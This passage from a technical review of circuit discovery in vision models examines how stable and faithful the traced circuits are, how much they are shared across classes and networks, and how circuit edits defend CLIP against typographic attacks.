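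Żukowska and colleagues repeated such a search, Vi-CD, on image classifiers. They traced 20 circuits per class, each from a different sample of 128 photographs. Circuits for the same class had a Jaccard index of 0.6 to 0.8, so two circuits of 200 edges would share between 150 and 178. Two random sets of 200 edges, out of the 2,041 in the graph, would share about 20 and have an index of 0.05. The circuits are therefore far from arbitrary, but dozens of edges in any one of them may change with a different sample.

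About a third of the edges (34.5%) appeared in at least 90% of the runs for a class. Edges leaving attention heads were less stable than the rest in both the supervised ViT-B and CLIP. This is a problem for object recognition because only attention heads move information between patches.

### Redundancy or an unstable method

Żukowska and colleagues interpret the imperfect overlap as redundancy in the network itself, where several partly overlapping circuits can recognise the same class. This is plausible, because a greedy search keeps only one of two interchangeable edges. They suggest treating the result as a distribution over possible circuits rather than a single correct one.

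But their results also point to sampling noise. When they increased the sample from 8 photographs to 128, the overlap rose steadily. They also note that small differences in which edges the search selects can grow as it continues. Redundancy can't explain the variation by itself, because the samples must still differ in some way that leads the search to choose different interchangeable edges. A third possibility is that different photographs need different edges. For example, one sample may contain more zebras in profile and another more zebras facing the camera.

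An experiment could separate these explanations. Take two circuits for the same class, A and B, and divide their edges into the shared core, those found only in A, and those found only in B. Then test the parts on new photographs:

| Explanation | Core alone | Core plus the extra edges of A or B | Full network with both sets of extra edges corrupted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Redundant routes | Fails | Works with either set | Large loss, though corrupting one set does little |
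| Weak edges near the threshold | Works | Works with either set | Little loss |
| Different photographs need different edges | Works on some photographs | Each set helps on photographs like its own sample | Losses depend on the photograph |

Corrupting the same number of random edges would show how much loss to expect from damage alone. Repeating the search on one fixed sample with the edges tested in different orders would show how much variation comes from the search itself. Żukowska and colleagues report neither experiment, so redundancy remains a reasonable hypothesis. The most likely explanation is that redundancy creates alternatives and sampling noise affects which ones the search finds.

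### Certified circuits

Anani and colleagues use repeated discovery to build the circuit as well as to check it. Their method works with any circuit search:

1. Delete each image from the set at random with probability $p_{\text{del}}$.
2. Run the search on the remaining images and record which units it selects.
3. Repeat this with 1,000 random subsets, counting each run as a vote on every unit.
4. Include a unit if it wins more than a share $\tau$ of the votes, and exclude it if more than $\tau$ of the votes go against it. Otherwise, abstain.

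Only the included units form the certified circuit. With $\tau = 0.95$, a tooth unit selected in 990 of 1,000 runs would enter a crocodile circuit. The method would exclude a wheel unit selected in 5 runs and abstain on a bird unit selected in 600. A statistical test allows for the limited number of runs, so a unit must be selected in somewhat more than 95% of them. Repeating the search takes little extra computation when it scores images separately, because the program can store the scores. For a ResNet-101, a certified circuit took 2.4 times as long to compute as an ordinary one.

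The votes also support a mathematical guarantee. Suppose someone adds, removes or replaces $r$ images in total. With probability $p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$, the random deletion removes all the images that differ, and the search receives exactly the same subset as before the edits. The edits can therefore change a unit's expected share of the votes by at most $1 - p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$. A unit that starts above $\tau$ keeps its majority as long as

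$$\tau - \big(1 - p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}\big) \ge \tfrac12, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor.$$

With a threshold of 0.95 and a deletion probability of 0.9,

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log 0.55}{\log 0.9} \right\rfloor = \left\lfloor \frac{-0.598}{-0.105} \right\rfloor = \lfloor 5.67 \rfloor = 5.$$

After five edits, the unit's share is still above 0.95 − (1 − 0.9⁵) = 0.54. After six, it could fall to 0.48.

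Guaranteeing stability against more edits requires more photographs. With a set of 50, a deletion probability of 0.9 leaves the search with five on average. For ResNet-101, Anani and colleagues found that accuracy dropped sharply beyond about three edits when they used 50 photographs and a fixed circuit size. With 100 photographs, accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary circuits up to five edits. Their main vision results use 50 photographs and a deletion probability of 0.6, which leaves about 20 per run but guarantees stability against only one edit. With 1,000 photographs, they could guarantee stability against 59 edits.

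Anani and colleagues prove that a unit in the certified circuit keeps its majority after edits within the limit, which is weaker than their claim that the circuit is provably unchanged. For example, one added photograph might make the search drop a certain unit whenever the subset includes that photograph. At a deletion probability of 0.6, the unit's share could fall from 100% to 60%. The unit would keep its majority, but a new certification would abstain on it because 60% is below the threshold. The proof does rule out a complete reversal, in which the new certification excludes the unit.

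The guarantee also doesn't cover the variation seen in Vi-CD, where a new sample can replace most of the photographs at once. Anani and colleagues repeated the certification with 40 random seeds and found an average overlap of 0.97. But every run started from the same photographs, so this mainly shows that 1,000 subsets are enough to make the votes stable.

### Results on shifted photographs

Anani and colleagues tested the circuits on four datasets that differ from ordinary ImageNet photographs. OOD-CV shows objects in unusual settings, poses and weather. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs chosen because they fool standard classifiers. The version of ImageNet-C they used contains blurred photographs, and ImageNet-O shows objects outside ImageNet's 1,000 categories. The units were channels of a ResNet-101, and the researchers set all channels outside the circuit to zero. The table gives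 percentages for the circuit size at which accuracy was highest.

| Dataset | Full network | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit | Channels kept (ordinary / certified) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet (photographs used in the search) | 78 | 83 | 95 | 70 / 34 |
| OOD-CV | 20 | 73 | 93 | 40 / 27 |
| ImageNet-A | 7 | 60 | 94 | 40 / 34 |
| ImageNet-C | 57 | 72 | 92 | 70 / 42 |
| ImageNet-O | 81 | 93 | 98 | 70 / 42 |

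The certified circuits were smaller and more accurate on every dataset. They also clearly outperformed circuits made from the same 1,000 runs by simple majority vote, so the strict threshold improves on averaging alone.

The improvement was much smaller in a ViT-B/16, where the peak accuracies of certified and ordinary circuits differed by at most about two points on any dataset. The improvement also depended on how the search scored channels. The results in the table use a relevance score. When the search instead ranked channels within each image, certification raised ResNet-101's accuracy on ImageNet-A only from 24% to 28%.

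The ResNet gains are large enough to warrant caution. A faithful circuit should reproduce the network's mistakes, but on ImageNet-A the certified circuits scored 94% while the full network scored 7%. As in the Vi-CD benchmark, the researchers tested each circuit only on images assigned to its own class, so removing channels that support other classes could raise the circuit's score.

ImageNet-O strengthens this concern. Its objects belong to none of the network's categories, so none of the network's labels can be correct. A score of 98% therefore appears to mean that the circuits gave their own class to objects of another kind.

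### Stable but wrong

A certificate of stability shows how the search responds to small changes in the images, but it doesn't show that the network uses the selected units. If a search returned the same arbitrary channels for any set of images, those channels would receive every vote and the result would be certified for any number of edits.

A less extreme failure could easily occur in practice. If the zebra photographs all show dry grass, the search may select the grass unit from every subset, and certification would then include it with full confidence. Replacing one photograph in 50 can't correct this bias, because the other 49 would still show dry grass.

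Certification can also remove units that the network does use. In the digital watch circuit, the included units responded to watch faces and dials, while the method abstained on units that mostly responded to hands and wrists. Anani and colleagues regard these units as spurious, and the circuit became more accurate without them. But if the full network uses wrists as evidence for watches, a faithful account of its behaviour should include them. Ablating the wrist units in the full network, with the watch still visible, would test whether the network relies on them.

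### Do sparser networks have simpler circuits?

Another approach is to change the network so that its circuits are easier to trace and check. Simpler networks are needed because complete accounts of networks' mechanisms have proved difficult. In December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted away from its long-term aim of fully explaining those mechanisms. Removing most of a network's weights might help, because fewer connections would remain to explain.

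*Sparse but not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) tested this idea in DeiT-III B/16, a supervised vision transformer. Zhang pruned the weights with the smallest product of weight size and typical input, then trained the network for two more epochs. With 70% of the weights removed, ImageNet accuracy fell only from 83.7% to 80.4%. Zhang used learned masks to find circuits for 100 classes, replacing inactive nodes with their average activations.

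| | Original network | 70% of weights removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Edges in the circuit | 32.4% | 12.9% |
| Nodes in the circuit | 29.0% | 41.6% |
| Circuit accuracy | 89.1% | 89.6% |

The circuits in the pruned network used 12.9% of the edges, compared with 32% in the original network, but a larger share of the nodes. Zhang points out that the drop in edges partly reflects the smaller number available, though this may explain nearly all of it. The pattern across pruning levels suggests that both percentages refer to the original network's edges. If so, the circuits used 43% of the edges that survived pruning, since only 30% remained. Pruning seems to have spread the computation over more nodes instead of isolating a simpler mechanism.

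Zhang also found that neurons and sparse features did not consistently become more selective for particular classes. Heat maps improved slightly after light pruning, but results were mixed at 70% pruning. These measures are substitutes for human understanding, as nobody was asked to interpret the units. The study also pruned a network that had already learned dense representations. Training with few weights from the start might work better, and earlier research found compact circuits in small language models trained that way.

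## What circuits share across classes and networks

A traced circuit explains how one network recognises one class. Comparing circuits shows whether a network uses separate components for each class, and whether training produces similar components in other networks.

### Measuring overlap

Circuits in the same network are subsets of the same edges, so the Jaccard index can compare circuits for different classes as well as circuits from repeated searches for one class. If the circuits for two corgi breeds have 200 and 240 edges and share 120, they contain 200 + 240 − 120 = 320 distinct edges, and their Jaccard index is 120/320 = 0.375.

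Even random circuits overlap somewhat. Two random sets of $a$ and $b$ edges from a graph of $N$ edges share $ab/N$ on average. In a graph of 2,041 edges, like the one Vi-CD searches in ViT-Base, random sets of 200 and 240 would share about 24, giving an index of 0.06. If both circuits contain a fraction $f$ of the edges, the chance index is about $f/(2-f)$, which rises quickly with size:

| Edges in each circuit | Edges shared by chance | Jaccard index by chance |
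| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 5 | 0.03 |
| 200 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 500 | 122 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 490 | 0.32 |

An index of 0.32 would be strong evidence of sharing between circuits of 200 edges but no evidence of it between circuits of 1,000. Unequal sizes also distort the index. If a circuit of 100 edges lies entirely inside one of 400, the index is only 0.25.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* compares circuits of sparse features using the Dice score, $2|A \cap B|/(|A|+|B|)$, and corrects for chance by subtracting the score expected from random sets. The researchers kept 100 features per layer and compared circuits for pairs of photographs. In all three networks, circuits for two photographs of the same class became more alike in the later layers, while those for different classes stayed dissimilar.

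Low overlap between two circuits doesn't prove that they work differently. In the language models studied in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, edges that recurred across at least three groups of inputs closed more than 99% of the performance gap, so the edges that varied between circuits added very little.

Different networks have no common list of edges, so researchers have to match features instead, usually by checking whether they respond to the same images. But a match may be only a correlation. For example, a fur-texture detector in one network and a dog detector in another would respond to many of the same images. In a stricter test, researchers move a part from one network into the other and check whether it still works.

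### Corgis, rifles and edges that every class uses

Żukowska and colleagues compared Vi-CD circuits for different classes in OpenCLIP. The circuits for the Pembroke and Cardigan corgis shared substantially more edges with each other than with those for revolvers or tench. The revolver circuit was closest to those for rifles and assault rifles and overlapped little with those for animals. The pattern held when the researchers compared only each class's core edges, which appeared in all 20 searches.

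Size alone can't explain why the corgi circuits overlapped with each other. If it did, the revolver circuit would also have overlapped more with these large circuits than with smaller circuits for rifles, but it did not.

It is harder to tell whether the overlap reflects meaning or appearance, since the two corgi breeds belong to the same category and also look alike. In OpenCLIP, the overlap could also come from the class names, because the network computes each logit from a text vector for the name. "Pembroke corgi" and "Cardigan corgi" share a word, as do "rifle" and "assault rifle", so the searches may have had similar targets before the network processed any image. Repeating the comparison in a supervised transformer would remove the influence of the text. To separate meaning from appearance, researchers could compare the revolver circuit with those for a hair dryer, which has a similar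 shape, and a cannon, which is another weapon.

Żukowska and colleagues also searched for circuits that handle two classes at once, using an equal mix of photographs from both. For every pair of Imagenette classes, most of the edges in the joint circuit also appeared in the separate circuits for both classes. This suggests that the network uses largely the same connections to recognize even classes as different as church and tench, and many of these connections may have little to do with either class.

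The count is generous, though, because it includes any edge that appeared in at least one of a class's searches. An edge that the search keeps in only 10% of runs has an 88% chance of appearing at least once in 20 independent runs. Counting only core edges would give a better estimate of how many edges all classes need.

Sharing an edge also doesn't mean sharing a signal, since the same edge might transmit stripes on one photograph and a steeple on another.

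The overlap affects how to interpret the test in which merged circuits told two classes apart. Żukowska and colleagues formed eight unions for each pair of Imagenette classes, using only circuits with more than 80% accuracy. If the church and tench circuits share most of their edges, their union differs little from the church circuit. Running the church circuit alone on photographs of both classes would show how much the tench edges contribute.

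### One transcoder for two networks

In *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* (2026), Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues compared circuits between pairs of large vision models. They extended the cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to several layers, so that its features could write to both networks. Training rewarded sparse activity and outputs that matched the original networks. They call the result Universal Circuits.

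They then pruned a circuit for each class in each network and looked at the features that both circuits kept. A few hundred shared features were typically enough to reach 89% to 98% of the full circuits' classification accuracy in both networks. If a full circuit were right on 80% of images, for example, 89% of its accuracy would be about 71%.

Hundreds of other features existed in both networks, but only one network's circuit included them. Two networks can therefore represent the same property but rely on it to different degrees when they recognise a rabbit.

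Joint training may exaggerate how much the networks share. Suppose network A has a fur feature and network B has a dog-body feature. In 100 photographs, both are active in 95 and only one is active in the other five. Let each active feature cost the transcoder 0.1 and each reconstruction error cost 1:

| | Cost of active features | Cost of errors | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two separate features | 95 × 0.2 + 5 × 0.1 = 19.5 | 0 | 19.5 |
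| One shared feature | 100 × 0.1 = 10 | 5 × 1 = 5 | 15 |

Training would prefer the shared feature, although the networks compute different things.

In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) trained one dictionary of features for three vision models. Joint training produced shared features that separate training had not found. These could be real similarities that separate autoencoders missed, or the joint training could have created them. Joint training didn't force every feature to be shared, since DINOv2 still had many of its own. Training a dictionary on one trained network and one with random weights would show how many "universal" features the method produces when there is little to share.

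In the most demanding test in the 2026 work, Thasarathan and colleagues moved a class from one network to another without taking any gradient steps in the receiving network. This is better evidence than a correlation because the transferred features had to produce the right prediction in the receiving network. But the transcoder had already learned from both networks' activations, so the transfer still depended on training. Success with one class also doesn't show how often transfers work.

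### The same feature, built the same way

Olah and colleagues proposed a standard for universality in 2020. Researchers would first show that the same features, not just correlated ones, form in many networks. They would then find matching features across several layers and show that similar weights connect them.

Olah and colleagues found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a ResNet. They also saw a couple of such early features in networks trained on Places365, a dataset of scenes, instead of ImageNet. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) reports that the high-low frequency detectors appear 29% to 33% of the way through each of the four networks it compares, and that each network has a family of these detectors covering all directions.

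Different circuits can compute the same recurring feature. A network could build a high-low frequency detector from smaller detectors that already respond to a change in texture in one direction. Or it could combine general detectors for fine texture on one side with general detectors for smooth areas on the other. Both circuits would produce a unit with the same response.

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* distinguishes these possibilities by examining the weights. The method, non-negative matrix factorisation, approximates the many kernels into a detector with two groups of input channels, each with one spatial pattern:

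$$W_{c,p} \approx h_c\, s_p + l_c\, t_p, \qquad h_c,\, l_c \ge 0.$$

Here $W_{c,p}$ is the weight from channel $c$ at position $p$, $h_c$ and $l_c$ measure how strongly the channel belongs to each group, and $s_p$ and $t_p$ are the two patterns. In InceptionV1, one group responded to fine texture in any direction, and the other to smooth texture. Where one group excited the detector, the other inhibited it. This matches the second way of building the detector.

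The researchers found the same two groups and nearly mirrored patterns in InceptionV1, AlexNet, InceptionV3 and a ResNet. Some of these networks lack InceptionV1's bottleneck, which compresses many channels into a few, so the bottleneck probably doesn't explain the pattern. The factorisation would return two groups from any set of weights, so the important evidence is what the groups respond to. This is the clearest case in which both a feature and its circuit recur, although the researchers only compared weights and did not exchange or ablate the parts.

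*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* describes a curve circuit in a transformer that has the same sequence of stages as InceptionV1's. The evidence is less complete than the weights were for InceptionV1, because gradient scores link the stages and attention may do part of the computation. It doesn't show whether the transformer, like InceptionV1, uses inhibition from curves at the opposite angle.

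Language models can behave similarly without sharing a circuit, which is a reason not to assume that circuits recur across vision networks. According to *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), two models trained from different starting weights can develop qualitatively different circuits for the same arithmetic task. Bhardia et al. (2026) found highly consistent circuits within the Qwen family, where a few attention heads write the relevant signal, but in other families the information emerged much earlier and was spread over more components. In vision networks, the evidence for recurring circuits comes mainly from early layers, where there may be fewer good ways to process an image.

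### A possible counterpart in mice

Olah and colleagues suggested that artificial networks might predict features that biologists had not yet found, which they would regard as extremely strong evidence for universality. Some neuroscientists had told them that high-low frequency detectors were a candidate for such a feature. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2026) described neurons with a preference similar to that of these detectors.

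Researchers recorded neurons while mice viewed 5,100 photographs, then trained convolutional networks to predict each neuron's response. For each neuron, they used the networks to generate 20 images that differed as much as possible but were all predicted to excite it strongly. They showed such images to the same mice to check the predictions.

Many neurons had a field of view with two parts. One part responded most strongly to a fixed pattern, and the other responded to almost any section of a certain texture. Images built with this structure excited the neurons 86% as strongly as the original generated images, compared with 31% for images with the texture in both parts.

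The neurons resemble high-low frequency detectors in preferring different levels of detail in their two parts. Of 1,200 randomly selected neurons, 77% preferred finer detail in the textured part, and about 5% preferred it in the fixed part. In another test, on the predictive models, nearly all the neurons responded most to images with an object boundary. A difference in fineness of detail alone defined the preferred boundary for 39% of them, and a difference in orientation alone for 22%.

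The researchers draw the parallel with high-low frequency detectors. Their search didn't assume that such neurons existed, which makes the similarity more convincing. But the boundary test used models of the neurons instead of the animals, and nobody has shown that InceptionV1's detectors have the same division into a fixed and a flexible part. Generating 20 varied images for each detector would be a simple way to check.

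The mouse evidence so far supports a shared feature, but not a shared circuit, between the brain and artificial networks. In a separate dataset with both activity and wiring, neurons tended to respond to more varied images than the neurons that supplied their input. This fits the idea that the brain builds flexible responses in stages, but it doesn't show that mouse neurons combine separate inputs for fine and smooth texture, as the artificial networks do.

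### From a flame to "angry"

Circuits for abstract concepts might also reuse parts that recognise objects. An icon for "angry" may show a flame and a frowning face, an example of metonymy, in which one thing stands for something related. Ding, Ma and colleagues, whose transcoders for icons appeared earlier under sparse features, asked whether vision transformers use features for concrete things to recognise the abstract concepts those things stand for.

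The researchers collected 269,610 icons for 1,355 abstract words that people find easy to picture. A language model listed the colours, shapes, objects and text in each icon. The researchers labelled each transcoder feature with the listed items whose presence best matched its activity, then traced the features back from the abstract concept's logit. The main analysis used three sets of 1,000 icons: pictures without the target word, pictures of the word itself, and mixtures of the two.

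A score called MassFlow divides the credit for a prediction among the features:

$$\mathrm{MF}(s) = \sum_t \frac{A_{s\to t}}{\sum_{s'} A_{s'\to t}}\, \mathrm{MF}(t),$$

where $A_{s\to t}$ is the positive contribution of feature $s$ to a later feature $t$, and the logit starts with a score of 1. If "flame" adds 3 to the "angry" logit and "face" adds 1, they receive 0.75 and 0.25. If "orange" and "pointed shape" add 2 and 1 to "flame", they receive 0.5 and 0.25 of the credit in turn.

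In CLIP, features for colours and shapes dominated at every layer, but the share of features for objects, text and abstract ideas gradually increased with depth. Some paths contained only colour and shape features, while others passed through object features. For icons containing the written word, a distinct path led from shape features to text features. DINOv2 showed similar changes across layers but a much weaker shift towards text.

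Three people then judged 300 links, each between a high-scoring feature and its abstract concept. Where a majority agreed, they found a specific relation in 74.6% of cases, compared with 22.9% when the researchers paired features with the wrong concept. Metonymy accounted for 45.6% of the real links. This control is weak because designers choose what to put in an icon for "angry", so almost any object in it is likely to suit the concept. Comparing high-scoring and low-scoring features from the same icon would test whether the circuit selects the meaningful ones.

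The links don't simply follow how often words occur together in CLIP's training captions. The average correlation between MassFlow and caption statistics was only about 0.07, though errors in the feature labels could also have lowered it.

To test whether the traced features affect the prediction, the researchers added noise to the paths with the most credit. At one of the stronger noise levels, disturbing half the MassFlow reduced the correct concept's probability about sevenfold. The same noise on matched random features had an effect several orders of magnitude smaller. The paths therefore affect the prediction, but they contain colours and shapes as well as objects. Ablating the flame feature while keeping "orange" and "pointed shape" would show whether CLIP's prediction of "angry" depends on recognising the flame.

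## Changing a network's behaviour through its circuit

If a circuit produces an error, changing the circuit should correct it. Testing this takes five steps:

1. Trace the circuit behind the error, using images on which the network makes it.
2. Choose an intervention, such as switching off a head or removing one direction from its output.
3. Measure how often the error still occurs on new images.
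4. Measure the harm to performance on ordinary images.
5. Repeat the measurements with random circuits of the same size, and with a simpler fix that needs no circuit.

The simpler fix shows whether tracing the circuit was worth the effort.

The most studied example is the typographic attack on CLIP, in which a word written on an image overrides what the image shows. Rajaram and colleagues weakened one such attack by setting a text circuit's channels to zero. Later researchers used larger sets of words and images and compared their edits with other defences.

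### Removing a text direction with Vi-CD

Żukowska and colleagues wrote ImageNet class names on photographs in three layouts: one large word, many small pieces of text, and text around the border. Some words worked much better than others. A large "orange" made CLIP classify 56.5% of images as "orange", while "projectile" never worked. They kept 13 effective words.

To trace the circuit, they ran Vi-CD with the photograph containing text as the clean image and the same photograph without text as the corrupted one. The behaviour under study is the error, so the search keeps the edges that carry evidence for the written word. The two images in each pair also match more closely than in inpainted pairs, because only the text differs.

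The next step was to learn what the text adds to each sender, meaning each component whose output travels along an edge of the circuit. The researchers recorded the sender's output with and without text, scaled both to length 1, and subtracted the second from the first. The average difference over 160 pairs gives a direction $v_p$ for each position $p$ in the image. During steering, the sender's output $h_p$ becomes

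$$h_p' = h_p - \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(c_p)\,v_p, \qquad c_p = \frac{h_p \cdot v_p}{\lVert v_p\rVert^2 + \varepsilon}.$$

Here $c_p$ measures how much of the text direction the output contains, $\alpha$ sets the steering strength, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose $h_p$ = (3, 2) and $v_p$ = (0, 0.5). Then $c_p$ = 1/0.25 = 4, and steering at $\alpha = 1$ subtracts 4 × (0, 0.5), leaving (3, 0). Steering at $\alpha = 0.5$ leaves (3, 1). If the output were (3, −2), $c_p$ would be negative, so the ReLU would set it to zero and the output would not change.

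The table gives percentages before and after steering. Attack success is the share of images that CLIP assigns to the written word.

| Layout | Attack success | Accuracy on images with text | Accuracy on ordinary images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large text | 39.1 → 2.8 | 34.7 → 50.0 | 57.0 → 55.8 |
| Small text | 39.4 → 1.6 | 34.7 → 49.1 | 57.1 → 55.7 |
| Border text | 39.5 → 3.1 | 34.4 → 45.0 | 57.1 → 49.9 |

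The researchers set $\alpha$ to the strength at which attack success falls by 90%, so the accuracy figures are more informative than the drop in attack success. The defence lowers accuracy on ordinary images by 1.2 points for large text and 7.2 points for border text. They attribute the larger drop to the more intrusive change to the image.

The figures for small and border text need checking. The paper gives detailed steering results for twelve words. In its separate list of attack rates, those words succeed on average 39% of the time as large text, 61% as small text and 67% as border text. Yet the steering results start from about 39% in all three layouts. Perhaps the researchers learned directions from each layout but tested them all on large text. If so, the 7.2-point loss would come from using border-text directions against large text, and the defence against border text would be untested.

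They also traced and tested each word separately, so the results don't show whether steering learned from "orange" would protect against another word an attacker might choose, such as "ambulance".

The comparison with other edges is evidence that the circuits contain edges important to the attack. Steering the same number of edges from outside the circuit reduced attack success only after accuracy had fallen badly, and strongly steering those outside edges up to the middle layers sometimes made the attack more successful. Within the circuit, steering only the edges into early layers was enough to weaken the attack.

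Random edges did better in a second experiment, which used a benchmark that inserts words for weapons into captions and measures how often harmless images retrieve those captions. Steering the rifle circuit lowered this rate from 11.7% to 4.9% without hurting ordinary retrieval. Steering random edges lowered it to 8.8%, so roughly 40% of the improvement didn't depend on finding the right circuit.

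### Switching off the heads that read text

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) traced the same error to attention heads. Their circuit is a list of heads with no edges between them. The method is also called Dyslexify, and the paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026.

They first trained probes on the class token. The written word became readable abruptly in the second half of the layers, while information about the object built up gradually. Attention layers made both easier to read and MLPs tended to make them harder, so the researchers searched only among heads. They ranked each head by how much of the class token's attention to patches falls on text:

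$$T_h = \sum_x \frac{\sum_{t \in \text{text}} A_{\mathrm{cls},t}(x)}{\sum_{t \in \text{patches}} A_{\mathrm{cls},t}(x)}.$$

If the class token gives 0.3 of its attention to text patches, 0.2 to other patches and 0.5 to itself, that photograph adds 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 to the head's score. The program then goes down the ranking:

1. Switch off the next head along with those already in the circuit, and measure accuracy on images with and without added text.
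2. If accuracy on images with text doesn't improve, skip the head. Stop after ten skips in a row.
3. If it does improve, add the head to the circuit, unless accuracy on ordinary images would be at least one percentage point below the original network's. In that case, stop.

The circuits ranged from 8 of 144 heads in ViT-B to 29 of 288 in ViT-L. Switching off a head here means setting its output to the class token to zero while leaving its output to the patches unchanged.

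When an image contains no text, the class token tends to attend to itself in ViT-B's most text-focused head. To test what the circuit's heads do, the researchers also varied this self-attention in them. The higher they set it, the less often the written word determined the prediction. In one example, the probability of "firearm" for a firearm labelled "banana" rose from 3.2% to 75.4%. This graded response is good evidence that the heads carry text information from the patches to the class token.

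Hufe and colleagues also tried a simpler defence, in which a text detector finds any writing in the image and a program blurs it. The table gives percentage accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes with a wrong word added to each image.

| Model | Unchanged | Dyslexify | Blurred text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B | 46.9 | 66.8 | 68.5 |
| ViT-L | 51.9 | 72.2 | 75.1 |
| ViT-H | 54.1 | 75.3 | 80.0 |
| ViT-G | 46.7 | 68.8 | 79.6 |
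| ViT-bigG | 61.9 | 78.6 | 80.8 |

Blurring worked better than Dyslexify in every model. It changed accuracy on ordinary images by at most 0.3 points, while Dyslexify changed it by less than a point in either direction. Dyslexify's practical advantage is that it adds no computation at each prediction, whereas blurring requires running a text detector on every image. Editing the circuit isn't obviously the better choice for someone who only wants a robust classifier.

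The comparison was closer with Defense-Prefix, which trains an extra token to put in front of the class names. In ViT-L, Dyslexify scored higher on two collections of real photographs with handwritten notes (71.0% against 62.2%, and 76.4% against 71.8%) but much lower on a third (60.6% against 82.8%).

Dyslexify also has two drawbacks that accuracy on ordinary objects doesn't measure. First, the edited models lose much of their ability to read. ViT-B's accuracy at matching a picture of a word to a short list fell from about 56% to 25%. Second, the edit protects only the class token, so text can still affect systems that use the patch vectors, as many vision-language models do.

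Losing the ability to read text may be acceptable when a task doesn't require it. Hufe and colleagues applied the method to a CLIP model for skin lesions. On one melanoma dataset, misleading text cut accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and the edit brought it back to 81.4%. The gains on the other three datasets were smaller, between 5 and 16 points.

### Choosing heads by what they pass on

Dyslexify ranks heads by their attention to text, which may select the wrong ones because a head can attend to text without passing on its content. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) raised this objection in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*. They trained sparse features on each head's output and scored heads by whether extra attention to text would strengthen those features. Averaged over five CLIP models, suppressing the selected heads gave 70.8% accuracy on a standard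 set of typographic attacks, compared with 66.1% for Dyslexify and 55.1% for the unchanged models. The two methods reduced accuracy on ordinary images by similar amounts.

One random circuit isn't enough for a control, because the effect varies widely between draws. For each model, they suppressed 20 random sets of late heads, each the same size as a set chosen by a related score. The average effect on accuracy under attack ranged from a loss of 5.1 points to a gain of 7.9, but the best draw in each model gained 11.7 to 16.5. The selected heads gained 12.8 to 23.3 and beat the best random draw in every model, though only by 0.2 points in the largest. Random suppression also did much more harm on ordinary images than suppressing the selected heads, with average losses of 4 to 12 points.

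The advantage nearly disappeared when Liu and colleagues edited the image encoder of a model that answers questions about pictures. On the easy and medium questions, a random set of heads did about as well as the selected set. On the hard questions, the selected heads gave 28 more correct answers out of 3,166.

They also reduced the harm to ordinary images by suppressing a head only when its output to the class token was unusually large. Under the related score, this cut the average loss from 1.0 points to 0.2, while accuracy under attack fell from 69.9% to 67.7%. A version that used one average direction per head to detect text in individual patches failed, because the heads' features respond to different words. This is a reason to doubt that the directions Vi-CD learns for one word would work for all words.

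### Removing graffiti from "freight car"

Even without an attack, a network can rely on spurious cues it learned from its training photographs. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* tested whether a circuit of sparse features could help remove this reliance from a supervised vision transformer. The researchers chose seven ImageNet classes with spurious cues that earlier work had identified.

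For each class, a person read the circuit for a single photograph containing the cue, with three features per layer, and picked out the feature that represented the cue. The "freight car" circuit included features for containers, wheels and graffiti. The person chose the graffiti feature, and the researchers ablated it. The program traced the circuit, but the person had to decide that graffiti is a bad reason to answer "freight car".

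A good edit should make the network score pictures of real freight cars above pictures that contain only graffiti. The area under the curve (AUC) measures how often this happens when one picture of each kind is drawn at random.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Average AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 84.9% | 0.854 |
| One feature ablated per class | 84.8% | 0.904 |
| SpuFix | 84.8% | 0.917 |

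The edit reduced the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 14.6% to 9.6%. SpuFix, which analyses all the training images of a class, reduced it to 8.3%. The edit achieved most of that improvement using only one photograph per class, which suggests that the chosen features matter across many images of their classes.

Overall accuracy is a weak check for harm here. Seven classes make up 0.7% of ImageNet, so a 10-point loss in each would lower overall accuracy by only 0.07 points. Accuracy on freight cars without graffiti would be a better measure. The comparison also lacks a control in which the researchers ablate another feature from the same circuit, such as containers. If ablating that feature raised the AUC as much, the person's choice of feature would have mattered little.

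### What a successful edit proves

When an edit corrects an error and comparable random edits don't, the altered activations must matter for that error. Żukowska and colleagues go further, treating successful steering as confirmation that Vi-CD's circuits are genuine mechanisms. That conclusion is reasonable for the senders but not for the edges, because steering, like patching a whole node, affects every component that receives the sender's output.

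Suppose a head in layer 6 writes a text signal, and the traced circuit contains its edge to a head in layer 10. The signal may really reach the prediction through a head in layer 8. Removing the signal at its source stops the attack in both cases, while patching individual edges with values from the image without text would tell them apart:

| Intervention | Signal travels along the traced edge | Signal travels along another edge |
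| --- | --- | --- |
| Steer the sender's output | Attack fails | Attack fails |
| Patch only the traced edge | Attack fails | Attack succeeds |
| Patch only the sender's other edges | Attack succeeds | Attack fails |

The evidence for the edges therefore comes from the search, not the steering. Comparing the circuit with random edges doesn't provide that evidence either, because the two edits can differ in which senders they alter and how many. For example, twenty edges in a circuit might start from only four heads, while twenty random edges might start from eighteen. A control that kept the senders and changed only the edges would give exactly the same result as steering the circuit.

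A successful edit does not establish exactly which heads belong to a circuit. In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), suppressing 15 heads of a ViT-H gave 76.3% accuracy under attack, and suppressing 24 gave 75.9%. Suppressing only 4 gave 66.5%, still well above the original 53.4%. The nine additional heads in the largest circuit could process text redundantly or have nothing to do with text.

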